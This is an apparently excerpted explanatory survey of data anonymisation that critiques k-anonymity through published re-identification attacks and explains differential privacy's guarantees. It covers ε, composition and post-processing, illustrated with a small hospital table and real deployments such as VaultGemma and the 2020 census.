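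Even with coarse values, the number of records per combination falls quickly as a table gains quasi-identifiers. Suppose a table has d quasi-identifiers, each coarsened to two values, such as "under 40" and "40 or over". There are then 2^d possible combinations. If a million records were spread evenly over them, 17 columns would leave about eight records per combination, and 20 would leave about one. Real records cluster, so common combinations would have many records, but unusual ones would still have one or two, and those belong to the people who most need protection.

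Mondrian has the same limit. If every cut halves a group, a table of n records allows at most log₂(n/k) cuts before groups fall below k. For the 480,189 subscribers in the Netflix file and k = 5, that is 16 cuts. Each record could therefore keep useful detail about roughly 16 films. The holder would have to blur the rest of the subscriber's viewing history almost completely, because any film could serve as a quasi-identifier.

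Coarsening can also lose useful detail within a single column. *VeriX-Anon* (2026) gives the example of three people aged 25, 27 and 63 whose ages all become "0–100". The group is private, but an analyst learns nothing from that range.

### Learning from the other groups

In the 2-anonymous table, a reader who knows that the 31-year-old woman has never needed an inhaler can rule out asthma and conclude that she has migraine. Machanavajjhala and colleagues called this a background knowledge attack. l-diversity only partly protects against it, by adding diagnoses to the group that the attacker has to rule out.

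The release can itself supply the background knowledge. The usual calculation of risk under l-diversity assumes that every way of assigning a group's diagnoses to its members is equally likely. Kifer (2009), in *Attacks on Privacy and deFinetti's Theorem*, attacked this assumption using Anatomy, a scheme that leaves the quasi-identifiers exact and publishes each group's diagnoses as a separate list. The hospital's eight patients might look like this:

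| Group | Patients | Diagnoses in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 F, 27 M | asthma, diabetes |
| 2 | 29 F, 31 F | asthma, migraine |
| 3 | 46 M, 52 F | cancer, diabetes |
| 4 | 49 M, 58 M | asthma, cancer |

Every group has two different diagnoses, so the table is 2-diverse, and by the usual calculation the 46-year-old man in group 3 has a 50% chance of having cancer. But the all-male group includes a case of cancer and the all-female group does not, so the cancer in group 3 is more likely to be his. Four groups are very weak evidence, but with thousands of them, an attacker can train a machine learning model on the release to estimate how diagnoses depend on age and sex, then apply it to the target's group. The attacker needs to know only the target's ordinary attributes. Kifer notes that Anatomy is one of many schemes whose risk calculations make the same assumption.

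The general link between sex and cancer does not depend on the target's record, and neither does the insurer's inference about Anna the smoker. But the fact that one of these two people has cancer does depend on their records, and combining it with the general link can turn a weak guess about the man into a strong one. A data holder who promised that nobody could be more than 50% sure of his diagnosis would be wrong.

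### What the algorithm's choices reveal

The 2-diverse version of the hospital's table has two pairs of younger patients and one group of four older ones. Mondrian would have cut the older group into pairs unless one of those pairs shared a diagnosis. A reader who knows this and the four patients' ages can work out that the shared diagnosis is cancer, the only one that appears twice in the group. So either the patients aged 46 and 49 both have cancer or those aged 52 and 58 do. If the reader also knows that the 52-year-old woman has diabetes, he can be certain that the two men, aged 46 and 49, have cancer. Without this reasoning, he would have put the chance for each man at two in three.

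Wong, Fu and colleagues introduced this kind of inference in *Minimality Attack in Privacy Preserving Data Publishing* (2007). It works because algorithms are designed to coarsen data no more than necessary, so any coarsening is evidence that the finer data would have broken the privacy rule. In their main example, the attacker becomes certain without any extra fact. Two men, Andre and Kim, were born in November 1930 and five other people in December. Two of the seven have HIV, and the rule is that HIV may make up at most half of any group. The published table gives all seven the birth date "November/December 1930". The five born in December could not have broken the rule, because even two cases would be less than half. The November pair must have broken it, so Andre and Kim both have HIV.

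Wong and colleagues then tried the attack on the Adult dataset, treating low schooling as sensitive and requiring 2-diversity. The rule was supposed to limit the attacker's confidence to 0.5, but the average was about 0.9 for the records that the attack exposed. For one of these records, the attacker could infer the schooling of an 80-year-old self-employed person with certainty.

Cormode, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Minimizing minimality and maximizing utility*, replied that careful design almost entirely removes the danger. They found that the attack does not affect a large class of algorithms, and that elsewhere it raises the attacker's belief by at most a small constant factor. In their experiments, confidence about any individual stayed low. The two papers tested different algorithms, and an attack that works against some is a reason to choose others. For instance, algorithms that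 form groups without using the sensitive values are not vulnerable to this attack. Plain Mondrian is one of them, but it also published the two men's cancer outright. Adding a diversity check fixes that leak but makes Mondrian vulnerable to the attack.

Cohen's downcoding attacks reveal the values that the holder coarsened, even if the holder treats every column as a quasi-identifier. For example, the 2-anonymous table lists both patients aged 24–27 as "F or M". If they were the same sex, the table would have listed that sex, as it does for the pair aged 29–31, so one must be a woman and the other a man. This doesn't reveal which row is whose, but in a table with many columns an attacker can combine such deductions to recover coarsened values.

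The attack applies to algorithms that coarsen values along a fixed scale, such as city, state and country, and go no further up the scale than the rule requires. Cohen proved that every such algorithm is vulnerable on certain kinds of data. In one construction, where the data form natural-looking clusters, the attacker narrows down at least three eighths of the attributes in a sizeable fraction of the records. In another, more contrived construction, the attacker almost always recovers every value in the table. Adding l-diversity or t-closeness does not help when every column is a quasi-identifier, because both then reduce to k-anonymity.

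The downcoding results are theorems about constructed data, and nobody has yet run the attack on a real release. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez object that algorithms that coarsen data as little as possible are very rare in practice, and Cohen agrees that, as far as he knows, no free software package guarantees such minimal coarsening. He replies that even a contrived counterexample shows that k-anonymity's protection depends on an assumption about the data that its users never state or check.

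A more recent attack targets ARX, a free anonymisation program that hospitals use. Researchers at the Cancer Registry of Norway chose it for more than five million screening records. ARX's local recoding option works in rounds, each time finding the narrowest ranges that still contain at least k records, grouping those records and removing them before it continues with the rest. Chhillar, Sutter and colleagues (2025) worked backwards from the anonymised data in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Anonymizing Clinical Data*. If a group with wide ranges overlaps one formed earlier, none of its members can lie in the overlap, because ARX had already removed every record there. If ARX did not use a narrower range inside the wide one, that range must have held fewer than k records. Their program lists every arrangement of the original records that fits these constraints.

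They tested it on 500 records from free clinics for uninsured people and refugees, and on American hospital data. The attack needed no outside information, and it reduced the number of possible originals for a group by an average factor of 7 to 39,000, depending on the settings. Larger values of k made the attack more effective because they forced ARX to use wider ranges, which overlapped more. For the hospital data with four quasi-identifiers, the factor rose from 37 at k = 3 to about 10,000 at k = 7.

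These factors overstate the danger. In that last case the average group still had more than 10^27 possible originals, and the attack identified nobody. In many groups one of the remaining arrangements isolated a single person, but the researchers needed the original data to tell which arrangement was correct. They did disprove the belief that, without outside information, every value inside a published range is equally plausible. The attack does not work on global recoding. ARX's developers added a warning about local recoding to the documentation in August 2025.

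### What recent work keeps

Although Chhillar and colleagues attack k-anonymity, they list good reasons for its popularity. Non-experts understand it, free software implements it efficiently, regulators accept it and the results remain useful for statistics. It also stops the simplest attack. If the Massachusetts hospital data had been 5-anonymous on ZIP code, birth date and sex, Sweeney could not have narrowed the candidates for Governor Weld's record to fewer than five.

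Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez offer the fullest defence of k-anonymity. They argue that the 1/k bound has a clear meaning for any k, and that a holder who can't predict what attackers know can treat every column as a quasi-identifier and change only the records with rare combinations. This would have covered the combination of attributes that exposed the edX students, although protecting a wide table this way removes detail. It would not have helped the two men with cancer, because their rows are identical in all three columns and already satisfy 2-anonymity with every column included.

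To deal with leaks from the algorithm, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez recommend probabilistic k-anonymity. Under this rule, someone who has the release, the algorithm and any outside file with names must have at most a 1/k chance of linking any person in that file to the right record. An algorithm fails the definition if an attacker can undo its choices to beat that limit. Rows no longer have to be identical, so the data holder can comply in other ways, such as shuffling ages among the patients in a group, which preserves the exact average age. However, counting rows no longer proves compliance, so someone has to prove that the algorithm meets the limit. Protecting diagnoses still requires adding l-diversity or t-closeness.

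Other recent work keeps k-anonymity's groups but changes how they are chosen or checked. In *Multi-Objective Optimization-Based Anonymization of Structured Data for Machine Learning Application*, Wei, Benson and colleagues (2025) make k-anonymity a fixed constraint, then search for groups that lose little detail while keeping the diagnoses in each as varied as possible. *VeriX-Anon* lets a data holder check whether an outside company it paid to k-anonymise a table did so properly. Both keep k-anonymity's assumption that an attacker has only one release to work with, which fails when a holder publishes two k-anonymous tables about the same people.

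## Differential privacy

The 1/k limit in k-anonymity holds only if the data holder has guessed correctly what attackers know. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy, a definition that needs no such guess. It limits how much any one person's record can affect the release, rather than what the released table looks like. An attacker can therefore learn little that depends on that record.

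Exact figures can't meet this definition. Suppose the hospital announces that exactly two of its eight patients have cancer. An attacker who knows seven of the diagnoses, only one of which is cancer, can conclude that the eighth patient has it too. The hospital therefore has to make its answer partly random, and the definition compares the probability of each answer with and without a given person's record.

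Call two datasets neighbours if they are identical except that one contains one extra person's record. A random procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′, in either order, and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If one person's record is added or removed, the probability of any event that depends on the release, such as "the published number is above 3", becomes at most e^ε times what it was (e is about 2.718), plus a small allowance δ. At ε = 0.1 the probability can change by about 10%, at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7 and at ε = 8 by a factor of nearly 3,000. If ε and δ are both 0, no record makes any difference, so the release is perfectly private but analysts learn nothing from it.

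### A noisy count of cancer patients

Suppose the hospital wants to publish the number of cancer patients with ε = 1 and δ = 0. One person's record can change this number by at most 1. The usual method is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at zero. The hospital sets the distribution's spread to the largest change one record can cause, divided by ε, so the spread here is 1. The probability density then falls by a factor of e for each unit away from zero.

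With the 46-year-old in the table the true count is 2, and without him it is 1. The two curves of possible answers have the same shape, but one sits one unit to the right of the other, so their heights never differ by more than a factor of e. If the hospital rounds the noisy number, the probabilities are:

| Published number | With the 46-year-old | Without him | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 11.2% | 30.3% | 0.37 |
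| 1 | 19.2% | 39.3% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 39.3% | 19.2% | 2.05 |
| 3 | 19.2% | 7.1% | 2.72 |
| 4 or more | 11.2% | 4.1% | 2.72 |

Suppose an attacker knows the other seven records, knows that the man has cancer, and thinks there is a 50% chance that he is in the table. If the hospital publishes 3, the attacker's estimate of that chance rises to 73%, and if it publishes 0, the estimate falls to 27%. No output can move the estimate further from 50%. The same figures apply to an attacker who knows the man is a patient but not what he has, because the count would also be 1 if he had another disease.

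*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for how much an attacker's belief about a person can change when δ = 0. If the attacker initially assigns a claim probability p, the updated probability lies between p/(p + (1−p)e^ε) and p/(p + (1−p)e^−ε). At ε = 0.1, an estimate of 50% can move only to between about 48% and 52%. The rule assumes that the attacker knows every other record, so outside information can't break this limit. *Differential Privacy* (2014), a paper on how to choose ε, describes this protection against outside information as a key benefit of the definition.

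The rounded count is correct only 39% of the time, which is poor for a table of eight patients. But the noise does not grow with the number of patients. If 2,000 patients had cancer, the published figure would be within 5 of the true count more than 99% of the time.

If the hospital publishes "3", nobody can tell from the number how much noise was added, if any. Anyone can check that a table is k-anonymous by counting its rows, but differential privacy is a property of the procedure, so an outsider has to examine the procedure and the software that ran it. Rerunning the procedure until the answer is close to the truth weakens the guarantee, because choosing among the answers is a different procedure. In their draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Near and Darais (2023) compare the software to cryptography,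 which is also easy to get wrong, and recommend using existing libraries.

### How many participants an attacker can detect

Imagine an attacker who uses a release to decide whether each of many people took part. S is now the set of outputs that lead the attacker to answer yes. The false alarm rate, α, is the probability of such an output when the person did not take part. The detection rate, π, is its probability when the person did. With δ = 0, the definition gives

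π ≤ e^ε × α

The definition also applies to the outputs that lead the attacker to answer no. Their probability is 1−α for someone who did not take part and 1−π for someone who did, so 1−α ≤ e^ε(1−π). This rearranges to

π ≤ 1 − e^−ε(1−α)

The detection rate can't exceed either limit. The table below assumes the attacker accepts a 1% false alarm rate. The baseline is a 1% detection rate, because an attacker who ignored the release and guessed that a random 1% of people had participated would detect 1% of participants.

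| ε | e^ε × 1% | 1 − e^−ε × 99% | Most participants an attacker can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 63.6% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 95.1% | 20.1% |
| 8 | 2,981% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An attacker can reach these limits using the noisy count. At ε = 1, the attacker could decide that the 46-year-old is in the table only when the unrounded number exceeds 4.9. This rule is wrong 1% of the time if he is absent and detects him 2.7% of the time if he is present. At ε = 8, the noise is so small that the rounded number equals the true count 98% of the time, so a participant has no meaningful protection against an attacker who accepts 1% false alarms.

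An ε of 8 still limits attackers who need a very low false alarm rate. If they wrongly flag only one in 100,000 non-participants, they can detect at most 3% of participants. Low false alarm rates matter when someone searches a city of a million for the 1,000 people in a study, since a 1% rate would mean wrongly flagging about 10,000 people.

The allowance δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data. Suppose a hospital has a million patients and independently publishes each patient's complete file with a probability of one in a million. This satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001, yet on average it exposes one patient completely.

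Data holders accept a δ above 0 partly because they often prefer noise from the Gaussian (normal) distribution, which can't satisfy the definition with δ = 0 at any ε. Kazan and colleagues show that δ isn't the probability that the ε guarantee fails, although people often describe it that way. In their example, employees rate a manager, who sees a noisy summary with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷. The paper proves that, with at least 99% probability, the manager's estimate of the chance that one employee answered a certain way stays between 48% and 52%. This is weaker than the "all but one time in ten million" that the common description implies.

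### One row or one person

The definition protects one record, and the holder decides what counts as a record, which is called the unit of privacy. Suppose the hospital's table has one row per visit, and the 46-year-old came ten times. If the unit is a visit, ε = 1 limits what anyone can learn about a single visit. But removing the man removes ten rows, so the limit for him as a person is ε = 10. An attacker might be unable to tell whether he came on a particular Tuesday and still be nearly certain that he is a patient.

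The meaning of ε also depends on the period it covers. In *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, Desfontaines compares a process with ε = 0.2 for each user's data from one day with a process with ε = 3 for each user's data from one month. The daily process gives a stronger guarantee for any single day, but its ε can add up to 6 over 30 days, so its guarantee for the whole month is weaker.

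Readers can easily miss the unit that a value of ε protects. Google once shared data on people's movements with researchers, using ε = 0.66. This value applied to whether a user had travelled from one small area to another during one week, but the resulting paper did not state this explicitly, so readers could have thought it covered everything about a user. The researchers published a clarification after others pointed this out.

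### What the guarantee leaves out

Near and Darais describe differential privacy as a promise that the results of an analysis will be about the same whether or not a person contributes data. The promise does not cover facts about the population, so an insurer could still use a differentially private study of smoking to raise Anna's premium, even though she took no part in it. It also does not prevent someone from learning about a person from relatives' records, as with the fifth sibling and the inherited disease.

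Differential privacy covers only what the holder deliberately releases. The hospital still has the original table, and Near and Darais warn that a breach of the raw data would completely nullify the guarantee.

### Training a model with noise

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. At each step, a program calculates a gradient for each example in a batch, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce the model's error on that example. The program then adjusts the parameters using the average gradient. An unusual patient can produce a very large gradient, and the model may memorise that patient's details.

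Differentially private training changes this step in two ways. The program first clips each example's gradient, shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed limit to that limit. It then adds Gaussian noise, in proportion to the limit, to the sum of the gradients before averaging. Clipping ensures that no example can change the sum by more than a known amount, just as no patient can change the cancer count by more than 1, which makes it possible to calculate how much noise is enough.

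Each training step causes some privacy loss, and developers combine these losses into a single ε for the finished model. Later use of the model, such as asking it questions, is post-processing and does not change this ε.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). The noise added at each step was only about 0.6 times the clipping limit, so one example's contribution could be larger than the noise. Much of the protection comes from choosing the examples for each step at random. The training data contained about 13 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of the 100,000 steps used about 518,000 of them. A given sequence was therefore used in only about four steps, and an attacker doesn't know which.

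The finished model has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each training sequence, so a test for whether a sequence was in the training data can detect at most 7.4% of those that were, at a 1% false-alarm rate. A longer document fills several sequences, and some documents appeared up to seven times in the data, with each copy counted separately. If ε is simply added across copies, a passage that appeared seven times is covered only by ε = 14.

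The developers also tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. They detected none, although they found some in every other Gemma model they tested. The test covered only copied or nearly copied text, so it does not show whether someone could detect that a sequence was in the training data.

Data holders can add noise to the data before training, during training, or to the parameters afterwards. Zhao, Kaafar and Kourtellis (2020) compared these options in *Not one but many Tradeoffs* and found that, for the same accuracy, adding noise during or after training allowed a stronger formal guarantee than adding it to the data.

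### Reading a published ε

Desfontaines lists dozens of differential privacy deployments with their parameters. The table below shows five of them and VaultGemma, with the maximum detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, calculated from the published ε and δ.

| Release | ε | Unit of privacy | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, US broadband coverage | 0.2 | user | 1.2% |
| Wikimedia, page views since February 2023 | 0.72 | user, one day | 2.1% |
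| VaultGemma | 2.0 | 1,024-token sequence | 7.4% |
| Israel's Ministry of Health, births in 2014 | 9.98 | birth of a single baby | nearly 100% |
| Microsoft and the International Organization for Migration, victims of trafficking | 12 | victim | nearly 100% |
| Apple, new words typed on its devices | 16 | user, one day | nearly 100% |

These figures don't rank the organisations by how well they protect people. Apple's devices add the noise before sending anything, so Apple sees only noisy data, whereas the other organisations in the table hold the original data. ε = 16 also overstates what an outsider can learn from Apple's combined results alone. Google estimates that a similar system, with ε = 10 on each device, gives ε = 0.32 against someone who sees only the combined data.

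In March 2025, NIST published the final version of its guidelines, by Near, Darais and colleagues, to help organisations judge claims about differential privacy. One example is a software vendor who promises that no one in a database can be re-identified. Differential privacy doesn't support that promise, because any ε above 0 allows an attacker to learn something. The 2023 draft states that two guarantees with the same ε and δ are not directly comparable if their units of privacy differ. It also arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, which Nextgov described in *NIST issues guidance on a mathematical approach to data privacy* (2023). Data collection and security are at the base, algorithms and their correctness are in the middle, and ε is at the top, so a small ε gives little protection if the lower layers fail.

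Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) wanted differential privacy claims to include ε and δ, the unit of privacy, the method of adding noise, who holds the raw data, and the results of attempted attacks. Few organisations publish all of this, and some publish no ε. Harvard researchers have launched a public registry where organisations report their own deployments, according to Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*. In September 2025, NIST proposed to host such a registry.

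### The dispute over large values of ε

*The Limits of Differential Privacy* (Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia, 2020) argues that many organisations claim to use differential privacy without providing its protection. An ε of 1 or less gives a meaningful guarantee, but it requires so much noise that individual records become nearly useless, so companies choose larger values. The paper reports that Apple's iOS 10 used ε = 14, which McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, called pointless.

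They consider repeated collection an even bigger problem. Apple counts each day separately, although the data still concern the same person. At the table's rate of 16 a day, ε could reach 480 in a month. They add that machine learning researchers keep ε between 2 and 8 partly by setting δ close to one divided by the number of records, which the lottery example shows to be dangerous.

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez renewed the criticism in 2025. They argue that if ε is too large for the proof to mean much, someone has to measure the leakage afterwards, and the main reason to use a formal guarantee was to avoid that work. They also object that differential privacy hides whether a person is in the data even when this is no secret, as in a national census, and so adds noise to common records that need little protection. But the noise that hides the 46-year-old's presence in the cancer count also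 hides his diagnosis, so a data holder can't necessarily drop one protection and keep the other.

Defenders reply that ε is an upper limit on leakage, not a measurement of it. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) points out that a better analysis of the same procedure can lower its ε by orders of magnitude without changing the actual leakage. A large ε may therefore reflect a crude calculation rather than high leakage.

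The US Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 for the 2020 census tables used to draw voting districts, a value that would allow nearly 100% detection. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of that value came from converting the Bureau's original guarantee, stated in another form of differential privacy, into a single pair of ε and δ. At 1% false alarms, the original guarantee is as strong as ε = 4.25, which limits detection to about 70%. This is better than the reported figure suggests but still weak, since an attacker who accepts 5% false alarms could detect up to about 95%. These tables are only one of six data products that the Bureau published from the same census, each with its own privacy loss.

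Measured leakage is often lower still, because the limit assumes an attacker who knows every other record and uses the best possible attack. Domingo-Ferrer himself argues that attacks on trained models rarely work well in realistic conditions. He cites a review in which no membership inference attack was both reliable and practical to run against an accurate model that had not overfitted (learned its training examples too closely). Zhao and colleagues found that the point at which leakage changed fastest depended more on the training method and its accuracy than on the formal guarantee.

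Domingo-Ferrer concludes from the weak attacks that differential privacy may be unnecessary for many models, since ordinary methods of preventing overfitting can protect people with less loss of accuracy. He cites one study in which they did. In another, researchers planted random sequences in a model's training text, and only differentially private training stopped the model from memorising them. He replies that random sequences are deliberately unusual and so exaggerate the risk. They do exaggerate it for the average record, but some real people have unusual records, and the earlier attacks on film ratings and census data worked best on those records.

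Measured leakage is not always low, either. When the hospital publishes its cancer count at ε = 8, an attacker who knows the other seven records can detect the 46-year-old 99% of the time with 1% false alarms. Real leakage falls furthest below the limit in complicated procedures, such as training a model over thousands of steps and releasing only the result. The critics are therefore right that an ε of 8 or more proves little by itself, though the noise may still protect people well, as the defenders argue. To find out, the data holder has to attack its own release, concentrating on the people with the most unusual records.

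## Which guarantees survive further analysis

Analysts fill gaps in a release, join it to other tables, train models on it and publish the results. Whether the original guarantee covers those results depends mainly on whether anyone has gone back to the original records. A computation that uses only the release is called post-processing. If the data holder publishes again about the same people, the question is how the guarantees combine, which is called composition.

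### Computing on a release

Post-processing cannot weaken differential privacy. Let M be the hospital's procedure and let g be whatever an analyst does with its output, such as training a model. Choose any set S of results that the analyst might get, and let T be the set of releases that g would turn into a result in S. The analyst gets a result in S exactly when the release is in T. For any neighbouring datasets D and D′, therefore,

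Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε × Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

The middle step applies the definition of differential privacy to T. If g makes random choices, as most training programs do, the argument holds for every possible outcome of those choices, and so it holds on average. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) gives essentially this proof, and *Formalization of Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) states the theorem for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof.

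The hospital can therefore round its noisy cancer count, or replace a negative count with zero, and keep the same ε. But replacing negative counts with zero makes small counts too high on average, as NIST (2023) warns in its draft guidelines.

The theorem's one condition is that g must not use the original records. *Smooth Sensitivity for Learning Differentially-Private yet Accurate Rule Lists* (2024) states this condition in a parenthesis, but most of the failures later in this section come from violating it.

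### What a model inherits from its training table

Suppose an analyst trains a model on the hospital's release and nothing else. Anyone who has the release could run the same training program, so an attacker can't learn anything about the patients from the model that they couldn't learn from the release. This holds for every training method and every kind of release, including a table with only the names removed.

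A model trained on the eight original rows may still reveal that the 31-year-old woman has migraine, because her row contains that information. A model can also expose information that is hard to see in the table. In Kifer's attack, a classifier trained on the release helps to work out which member of a group has cancer. A data holder who wants to know how much a release reveals has to consider the best analysis anyone could run on it, including analyses that nobody has invented yet.

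The privacy guarantee for a model trained on released data therefore depends on what the data holder proved about the release. If the release is differentially private, the same limit on every attacker applies to the model. At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-participants can detect at most 2.7% of participants, whether the attacker has the noisy figures, a chart of them or a model trained on them.

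k-anonymity describes only the shape of a table, and a model has no rows to count. "Trained on 5-anonymous data" means only that the model reveals no more than a 5-anonymous table would, and such a table can reveal that everyone in a group has cancer. The number 5 puts no limit on what an attacker can learn from the model about a patient's diagnosis.

Post-processing can also make a k-anonymous table lose its k-anonymity. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez give sampling as an example. If an analyst keeps a random half of the rows in the hospital's 2-anonymous table, some groups will probably shrink to one row, so the sample will no longer be 2-anonymous. The patients are no worse off, since the attacker could have had the full table. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) mentions this kind of failure only in a footnote, as "syntactic" and less interesting.

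Probabilistic k-anonymity survives post-processing, according to Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, because it limits the chance of correctly linking a record to a person, however the table is structured. That limit still applies to a model trained on such a release, but it doesn't restrict what the model reveals about diagnoses.

### Guessing the exact ages

Filling in coarsened values shows why the shape of a table is a poor measure of risk. The oldest group in the 2-anonymous table has two rows, which both give an age of 52–58 and a sex of "F or M". One has asthma and the other diabetes. An analyst whose software needs exact values might let it predict them from the other columns, with this result:

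| Row | Released | After imputation | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 52–58, F or M | 53, F | 58, M |
| Diabetes | 52–58, F or M | 57, M | 52, F |

The software never had the true ages, and in this case it linked the woman to the wrong diagnosis. The analyst only appears to have undone the anonymisation, because each row now has a unique combination of age and sex and counting rows gives k = 1.

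An attacker who understands how the analyst filled in the table will ignore the new values and still give the 52-year-old woman a 50% chance of having diabetes. With thousands of rows, the software might guess correctly more often by using the higher rate of diabetes among women in their fifties, but the attacker could have found that pattern in the release. Imputation adds no information about anyone, though a careless reader may mistake the invented ages for real ones and identify the wrong person.

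Joining the release to outside data is different, because the outside table adds new information. That table may identify patients if the hospital has only removed names, or if it covers a combination of columns that the holder of a k-anonymous table did not protect, as LinkedIn did for the edX students. Under differential privacy, ε still limits what the release can add to the outside table, but not what that table reveals by itself.

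### Two hospitals, one patient

Suppose the 52-year-old woman also attended a second hospital, which publishes its own 2-anonymous table. Someone who knows her age and sex, and that she went to both, can find her group in each:

| Release | Her group | Diagnoses in the group |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 52–58, F or M | asthma, diabetes |
| Second hospital | 50–54, F | diabetes, migraine |

Diabetes is the only diagnosis in both groups. If both hospitals treated her for the same condition, she has diabetes. Each group has two rows with different diagnoses, so 2-diversity would not have prevented this.

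Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, called this an intersection attack. It works because these methods publish the sensitive values exactly and usually let an attacker tell which group a person is in. The researchers tested it on 30,162 records from Adult and 70,187 from another American census file. From each file they drew two subsets with 5,000 people in common, anonymised them separately and treated occupation as the sensitive attribute.

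At k = 5, the attack narrowed the possible occupations to one for about 12% of the shared people in Adult and about 60% in the other file. It narrowed them to four or fewer for more than 60% in Adult and about 95% in the other file. One likely reason for the difference is that Adult has only 14 occupations and the other file has 247, so two groups from Adult are more likely to have several occupations in common by chance.

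Larger values of k exposed fewer people, and additional releases exposed more. l-diversity and t-closeness reduced this exposure but did not prevent it, and they made the data much coarser. For the larger file with k = 10, the average group had 45 people. Adding l-diversity with l = 5 raised the average to about 450, and adding t-closeness with t = 0.4 raised it to nearly 1,300.

These figures are close to a worst case. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew who was in both subsets and could always find the right group. Each person also had the same occupation in both subsets. Two hospitals, however, may treat the same patient for different conditions, which would leave the attacker with no common diagnosis or a misleading one. Still, a chronic illness would appear in both hospitals' tables, and neither hospital can rule out the attack on its own because it doesn't know what the other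 will publish.

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez defend k-anonymity, but even they consider it unsuitable for repeated releases about the same people. They note that a data holder can safely merge k-anonymous tables about different people.

Publishing only averages can still reveal an individual's data. In an example from *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, a company with 25 employees announces an average salary of $500,000. It hires Rick and updates the average to $505,000. Rick's salary must be 26 × $505,000 − 25 × $500,000, or $630,000.

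Some definitions based on probability also fail when a procedure runs more than once. In the Pufferfish framework, the data holder specifies which facts are secret and what attackers might already believe, and a privacy definition can then limit how much a release changes those beliefs. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) constructs procedures that leak nothing by this standard when they run once but give no meaningful privacy when they run twice.

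### How ε adds up

Differential privacy also weakens with every release, but by a known amount. Suppose a hospital publishes two figures about the same patients with independent noise, one with ε₁ and the other with ε₂, and δ = 0 for both. The probability of any pair of figures is the product of their separate probabilities. Removing one patient changes the first probability by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it changes the product by a factor of at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). The two releases together therefore satisfy differential privacy with ε = ε₁ + ε₂.

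Ten releases with ε = 1 therefore have a total ε of 10. If an attacker accepts a 1% false alarm rate, the maximum share of participants he can detect rises from 2.7% to more than 99.99%. Suppose the releases are ten noisy counts of cancer patients. The attacker can average them to cancel out most of the noise. With the best method, he would detect the 46-year-old about two thirds of the time. This is well below the maximum, but it leaves little of the original protection.

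To keep the total at ε = 1, the hospital would have to publish each of the ten counts with ε = 0.1, which makes the noise ten times as wide. Each count would then be within 46 of the truth 99% of the time, which is a small error for 2,000 cancer patients but far too large for a count of two. The privacy budget is the total ε that practitioners are willing to allow.

If each release covers a separate group and no one belongs to more than one group, the combined ε is the largest ε used for any group. Each of the eight patients has one diagnosis, so the hospital can publish a noisy count for each of the four diagnoses at ε = 1, and the total is 1, not 4.

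Tighter rules exist for long series of releases about the same people. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, shows that simple addition can't be improved if δ = 0, because some sets of outputs do reach the full limit. With Laplace noise, however, this requires every noise value to fall on the same side, which for ten releases happens about once in a thousand times. Allowing a small δ lets the holder set such rare outcomes aside. For k releases with the same ε, one standard rule then gives

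total ε = ½kε² + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

For 100 releases at ε = 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, the formula gives a total ε of about 5.8, while addition gives 10. The reduction grows with the number of releases, so these rules matter most for training, which may involve thousands of noisy steps. They help little with a few weakly protected releases. For ten releases at ε = 1, the formula gives about 21.6, so the simple sum of 10 is the better bound. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) derives the best possible rule of this kind.

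Steinke emphasises that data holders do not have to coordinate for their guarantees to combine. If each of the two hospitals publishes with ε = 1, their combined releases about the 52-year-old woman have ε = 2, even if neither hospital knows about the other. In practice nobody calculates that total for her, and someone with records at dozens of organisations may have a large total that none of them could calculate.

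This arithmetic does not cover exact releases. NIST points out that publishing exact statistics doesn't weaken the guarantee of a separate, noisy release, but that guarantee doesn't protect the exact statistics either. If the hospital prints the true number of cancer patients in its annual report, the noisy count still has ε = 1, but this does not protect the 46-year-old from what the true number reveals.

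### Where the original records come back in

A published ε covers only the steps included in its calculation. Data holders often also use the original records before or after adding the noise, and the proof does not apply to those uses.

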